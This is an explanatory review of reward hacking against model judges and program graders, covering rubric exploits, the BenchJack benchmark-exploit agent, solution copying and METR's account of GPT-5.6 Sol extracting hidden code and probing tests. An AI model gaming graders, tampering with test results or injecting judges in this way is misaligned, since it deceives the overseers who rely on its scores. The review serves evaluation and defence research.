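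In six of the eight runs, the model found the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The table shows when this started. The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
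|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that were about as common in good answers as in bad ones spread early. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so it took more than 450 steps to spread. There were only six runs, but the order in which features spread within each task stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. A short trial run can therefore show no exploitation even if the judge has a serious bias. The researchers suggest that the two runs without exploitation may also have been too short.

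### When the judge's score and the quality diverge

Ordinary rubric-based training can go wrong without a planted bias. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on medical or science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to questions from a separate benchmark.

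In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to train Qwen 2.5 7B. They checked the results with a panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3 4B with a small ByteDance model as the judge. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble a training rubric. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for the particular user.

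| Training run | Independent measure | Best or starting value | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | Claude's grades, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2% (step 240) | About 28% (step 600) |
| Yang and colleagues, science | Claude's grades, ResearchQA | 67.5% (near step 200) | About 46% (step 600) |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine | HealthBench | 0.293 (step 200) | A quarter of the gain lost (step 450) |
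| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Appropriateness | 54.1% (untrained) | 26.0% (step 300) |

In the first run, GPT-4o-mini's score for the same benchmark answers kept rising, reaching 72%, and the gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29 to 44 points. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge could not cause this, since it would change all of that judge's scores by the same amount. That is correct, but they acknowledge that Claude's errors could also change as the answers change.

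*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* avoids this objection because the same judge measured both coverage and appropriateness. Coverage rose from 26.6% to 32.1%, while appropriateness fell by more than half. After training, the model's answers were four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in a long text.

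In another case, a model gained credit by stating that its answer was correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) regraded such answers with instructions not to give credit for these claims alone, and the average score fell from 0.83. At one checkpoint, all eight answers received full marks on 41% of the questions. The model can't learn from the rubric score on those questions because the score doesn't distinguish between the answers.

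The general pattern is older than rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026), which presents a method for repairing rubrics before training, cites a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues about reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. Training a language model to score well on one eventually lowered its score from a better "gold" reward model.

### Is the judge or the rubric at fault?

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their training with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained model's answers, this judge agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected.

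| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise under GPT-4o-mini could have happened without an increase in the number of wrong credits, because a model that stops improving earns fewer genuine new credits and the wrong ones then make up a larger share. The HealthBench results are clearer. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint and reached 0.316, above the weak judge's peak of 0.293.

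The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of these mistakes, the judge gave credit for a multi-part criterion when the answer met only some of its parts. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point instead of the required one.

A better judge can't correct for a bad rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

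Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer can go wrong. The researchers haven't tested whether rebalancing the weights would help.

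*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. When scores are summed, a reminder to drink water can earn as much as the decision to call an ambulance, and it is much easier to write. Before training, the researchers tested the reward by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Any developer can run this test on a rubric before training.

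When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit only if every criterion in a group was met, appropriateness after training was 34.9% instead of 26.0%. Their full method, which also rewrites each group and adds conditions that void its credit, reached 36.8%. This is good evidence that the way of combining criteria matters, but both results are far below the untrained model's 54.1%.

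### Which remedies work during training?

#### Stronger judges and several judges

Using a stronger judge is among the best-supported of the remedies tested. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, it reduced the loss of overall quality, as graded by the judges without a rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. It also costs much more, because the judge has to grade every answer in training.

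None of these experiments used a panel of different judges as the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced exploitation without eliminating it. Shared errors would limit the benefit here too, and training would favour answers that every judge on the panel grades too highly. Training a judge to give the same verdict in both orders doesn't help, because these rewards come from grading one answer at a time.

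#### A held-out judge and early stopping

A judge that takes no part in training can show when to stop. It can be an expensive model, because it grades only occasionally. Stopping when Claude's score peaked would have avoided a loss of about 3 points in the medical run by Yang and colleagues and about 21 in the science run. The training judge's score could not have shown when to stop, because it was still rising. A developer who selects the best checkpoint this way should use a third measure to report the final quality, because the score used for selection tends to be a little too high.

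Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated

Δ = log-probability of the answer without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric

averaged per token. As the model learns to write what the rubric asks for without seeing it, Δ rises towards zero. Within each run, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. That is useful but coarse when the medical comparison covered only 450 steps.

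Early stopping can't help if quality falls from the start. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that appropriateness fell from 55.8% to 35.9% within the first 50 steps of retraining its medical models.

#### Limiting drift from the starting model

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an exploit starts at 1% and earns a reward of 1, while all other answers earn 0.5. With β = 0.1, its share grows to 60%. With β = 0.5, it grows to only 2.7%, but so would an excellent answer that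 started at 1% and earned the same reward. The penalty limits how much the model changes, whether or not the reward is deserved.

The experimental results are consistent with this. Zhao and colleagues' run collapsed despite a weak penalty. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger penalty restored appropriateness only by bringing the model back close to where it started, so it had learned hardly anything. (Values of β aren't comparable between studies because training programs scale rewards differently.) Halving the maximum answer length didn't help much either. Answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness was only 27.1%.

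#### Changing the rubric at every step

Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no fixed trick would always earn a reward. Removing half raised the average score Claude gave the 8B model over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science, with no extra judge calls. The ordinary runs peaked at 31.2% and 67.5%, so stopping them in time would have worked better than continuing with random removal. The two remedies can be combined, and the best checkpoints with half the criteria removed scored slightly higher, at 31.5% and 69.8%.

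#### Searching the training logs

Developers can also have a language model compare early and late answers for signs of an exploit. In the six runs where the model being trained exploited a planted bias, the best such system from Wang and colleagues placed the start of the exploit within the reference interval four times and missed the interval by five or six steps the other two times. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six exploits. Every run contained an exploit, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the system would raise a false alarm.

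### Can training against a judge improve a model?

The best independent check is a test with an answer key. For models trained on science rubrics, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. With ordinary rubric-based training, Qwen3 4B's score rose from 41.1% to 44.7% and Qwen3 8B's from 42.9% to 49.8%, averaged over three runs. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the larger gain amounts to about 14 more correct answers.

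Better test results didn't guarantee that written answers improved. The 4B model's appropriateness in science fell by 11.2 points. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. In writing, both judges preferred the trained model in at least 98% of comparisons, but human readers haven't confirmed the improvement. The researchers don't know why writing improved while medicine got worse.

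The runs by Wang and colleagues allow the cleanest comparison because they include the same training without the planted bonus. Each cell shows the model's score on a benchmark for the kind of task it trained on.

| Model | Instructions (IFBench) | Health (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
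| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Without the bonus for self-praise, training improved both scores, though only slightly for instructions. Adding the bonus left the model worse at both tasks than before training. Even without it, the model's score on WritingBench, a separate writing test, fell from 4.5 to 4.4 after instruction training and to 4.1 after health training.

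## Are graders written in code harder to fool?

For maths and programming tasks, a developer can often replace the judge with a program. Self-praise and neat formatting have no effect on a program that runs the submitted code and checks the result. The program also grades each submission separately, so answer order can't affect the grade. But it checks only what its author specified, and a model may be able to tamper with it if both run on the same computer.

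### How a program grades

The simplest method is exact matching, in which a program extracts the final answer, standardises its notation and compares it with an answer key. Unit tests run the submitted code on chosen inputs and check the output. For agents, which are language models that use software to carry out multi-step tasks, a program can inspect the final state of the computer, for example by checking whether the right file is in the right folder.

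SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, uses unit tests. Each problem is a reported issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). A program then runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen, and the patch must pass all of them. The tests in the first group failed before the original human fix and passed after it. Those in the second group passed both before and after, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

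Programs can be very sensitive to notation, though they aren't biased towards one layout over another. "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, yet a program that compares text may reject one of them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the right one. Such rewrites are irrelevant changes, just as swapping two answers is, so a program can fail the invariance requirement too. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more, as a tolerance of 0.01% would allow.

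### Full marks without solving a task

In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley presented an agent built to exploit the graders of eight agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the agent scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA (questions for general AI assistants) and 73% on OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer), without solving any of the tasks.

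The team's paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed in May. It tested ten benchmarks with BenchJack, a system that searches a benchmark's code for flaws and writes an exploit. Each exploit had to go through the official grading process and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. The exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine benchmarks and worked on less than 90% of tasks in the tenth, AgentBench. The paper sorts the flaws into eight kinds.

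| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent can alter the environment in which the grader runs |
| Reachable answers | The agent can find the reference solution |
| Execution of untrusted code | The grader runs material that the agent controls |
| Prompt injection | A model judge follows instructions in the submission |
| Weak text matching | The right keywords are enough to pass |
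| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Trust in untrusted output | The agent can change the results that the grader reads |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires |

Poor isolation and reliance on untrusted output enabled the most exploits, because one such flaw can expose every task in a benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers had checked, the submitted patch could change the test results that the grader read.

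An exploit rate is a minimum, because a better exploit may work on more tasks. OSWorld's rate, for example, was 73% in April and above 90% in May. The rate also measures what a purpose-built exploit can do, not how often models cheat. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 13 leading models exploited script-based graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%.

Some of that cheating has affected published results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Wang and colleagues cite a similar case on SWE-bench, where IQuest-Coder-V1 copied about a quarter of its correct answers. Excluding those answers would lower its reported score from 81.4% to about 61%, although it might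 have solved some of those problems without copying.

After a coding agent patched the flaws in each benchmark, the original exploits rarely worked. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. The others, including SWE-bench Verified, had design faults that a small patch can't correct, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. Three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks on the four better-designed benchmarks to under 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena (a set of web-browsing tasks). These figures cover only the exploits that BenchJack found. Claude Code carried out both the attacks and the repairs, so a different attacker might find flaws that it missed.

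### Passing the tests without fixing the problem

A wrong patch can also pass without any tampering. *SWE-ABS* (2026) explains that the tests may never run the code that the patch changed, or may accept behaviour that only looks right. When the right outcome is to change nothing, an agent that does nothing passes a check of the final state. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* lists this among the faults of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

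For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, without knowing who had written each one. (METR is a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, and a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches fixed the problem but were badly written, so this estimate isn't the tests' rate of false acceptances.

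### Tests that reject correct solutions

Unit tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the description left open. One problem asked for a program to read type hints, but the tests failed unless the solution contained a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. The original fix for one maths problem had dealt with three issues, and the tests covered all three, but the model was told about only one. (Wang and colleagues describe this audit as finding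 tests that wrong solutions could pass, which is the opposite of its main result.)

The 59.4% applies only to a set of problems that OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated. A test with hidden requirements also favours a model that has memorised the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included details from the project's release notes.

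OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in July. By then, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

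The best model scored 80.3%, so it passed about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The investigator agents named weak tests as the main problem in about 30 tasks. On at least 26 others, the model must have met a requirement that the description omitted or obscured, by guessing it, remembering it or finding the solution. The benchmark therefore had errors in both directions, which partly cancelled out in the total score.

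### One model, three time horizons

When a model exploits a grader, there may be no correct way to score the attempt. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests.

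| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tests can measure |

Each method makes an assumption about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that it couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, so the result may be too low, while counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved all of them. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and would favour the model if it cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't solve. Cheating that METR didn't detect counts as success under all three methods.

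The long tasks matter because there are few of them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement and believes, based on other evidence, that GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of its competitors.

### Programs and judges compared

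The clearest comparison in Gupta and Joshi's survey is a study that tested both kinds of grader on MATH-500, a set of maths problems.

| | Program | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, MATH-500 | 0% | 33.6% |
| Right answers rejected, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| Main weaknesses | Unusual notation, missing or overly strict tests, tampering | Persuasive or near-empty answers, style, prompt injection |
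| Cost | Low per answer, high to write and check | One or more model calls per answer |
| Suitable tasks | Those with a result that code can check | Almost any written answer |

These errors affect how well a grader separates two candidates. If it accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share r of right ones, then

measured score = a + (1 − a − r) × true score

Suppose two candidates have true scores of 60% and 50%. With the MATH-500 figures, the program would score them 53.8% and 44.8%, a gap of nine points instead of ten. The judge would score them 63.7% and 58.7%, a gap of only five. The formula assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates for both candidates, which is false if a program rejects notation that one candidate uses more often than the other.

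Programs aren't always better graders. On general science questions, rule-based checkers rejected 42–65% of right answers. Most judges are too lenient, but one model trained to score maths answers was too strict, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of right ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a grader is too strict or too lenient depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model.

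Graders written in code need little computing power to run, but producing good tests for them takes a lot of work. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems to create SWE-bench Verified, and many faults remained.

### Combining programs and judges

A judge can give a second chance to answers that the program rejects, or it can check answers that the program accepts. The two arrangements have opposite effects. Applying the MATH-500 error rates and assuming that the two graders make their errors independently gives these figures:

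| Answer passes if | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The program accepts it | 0% | 10.4% |
| Either grader accepts it | 33.6% | 1.7% |
| Both graders accept it | 0% | 24.9% |

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) recommends using a program alone where its rules are reliable, and combining it with a model judge where the rules reject too many correct answers. The table suggests that having the judge review rejected answers is worthwhile only if it rarely accepts wrong ones. The measured benefits were modest in training, where a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite one study that found a gain of 2.3 points for 25.7% more training time, and another that found gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time with a very small judge. The second study did not report how often its judge accepted wrong answers.

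For agents, the grading program can run its tests in isolation, which prevents tampering, while a judge reads the transcript of the agent's actions. The judge may notice the agent copying a solution from a project's history, which tests would not detect.

The evidence is stronger for secure graders than for transcript review. In one study, strengthening the graders reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering honest success. In another, a model searched transcripts for artificial examples of cheating by coding agents. Comparing ten transcripts at once raised its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, from 0.45 to 0.63. It scored no more than 0.4 on the "semantic" kinds of cheating. None of these studies tested secure graders and transcript review together.

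A secure grader also makes a reviewer's warnings less reliable, because there is less cheating to find. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. About half of the reviewer's flags are correct if 6.5% of runs contain an exploit, but only about one in nine is correct if 0.8% do. A developer would need people to check the flagged runs before disqualifying anyone. The reviewer is also a judge reading text written by the agent, so prompt injection may work on it too.

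Judges can also inspect tests before anyone uses them to grade agents. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each problem's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. They counted a problem as too strict if both judges answered no. On 206 problems with known labels, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Claude alone had the same rates, so adding the second judge doubled the number of calls without improving the result. GPT-6.1 Sol alone caught 94% but wrongly flagged 18%.

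The pair flagged 23% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. Claude then loosened the tests for the flagged Verified problems, and programs checked the new versions. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, 61% passed the loosened ones. Counting the patches that passed as correct would raise leading entries' scores by up to 12 points.

Some of those patches may be wrong, because looser tests also let more bad patches through. When the researchers forced Claude to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. METR's maintainers also reviewed a few rejected patches and found valid ones on only 1 of 27 issues. That sample is too small to rule out a rate of nearly 20%, and it wasn't limited to problems with suspicious tests. Even so, 61% probably overestimates the share of rejected patches that were correct.
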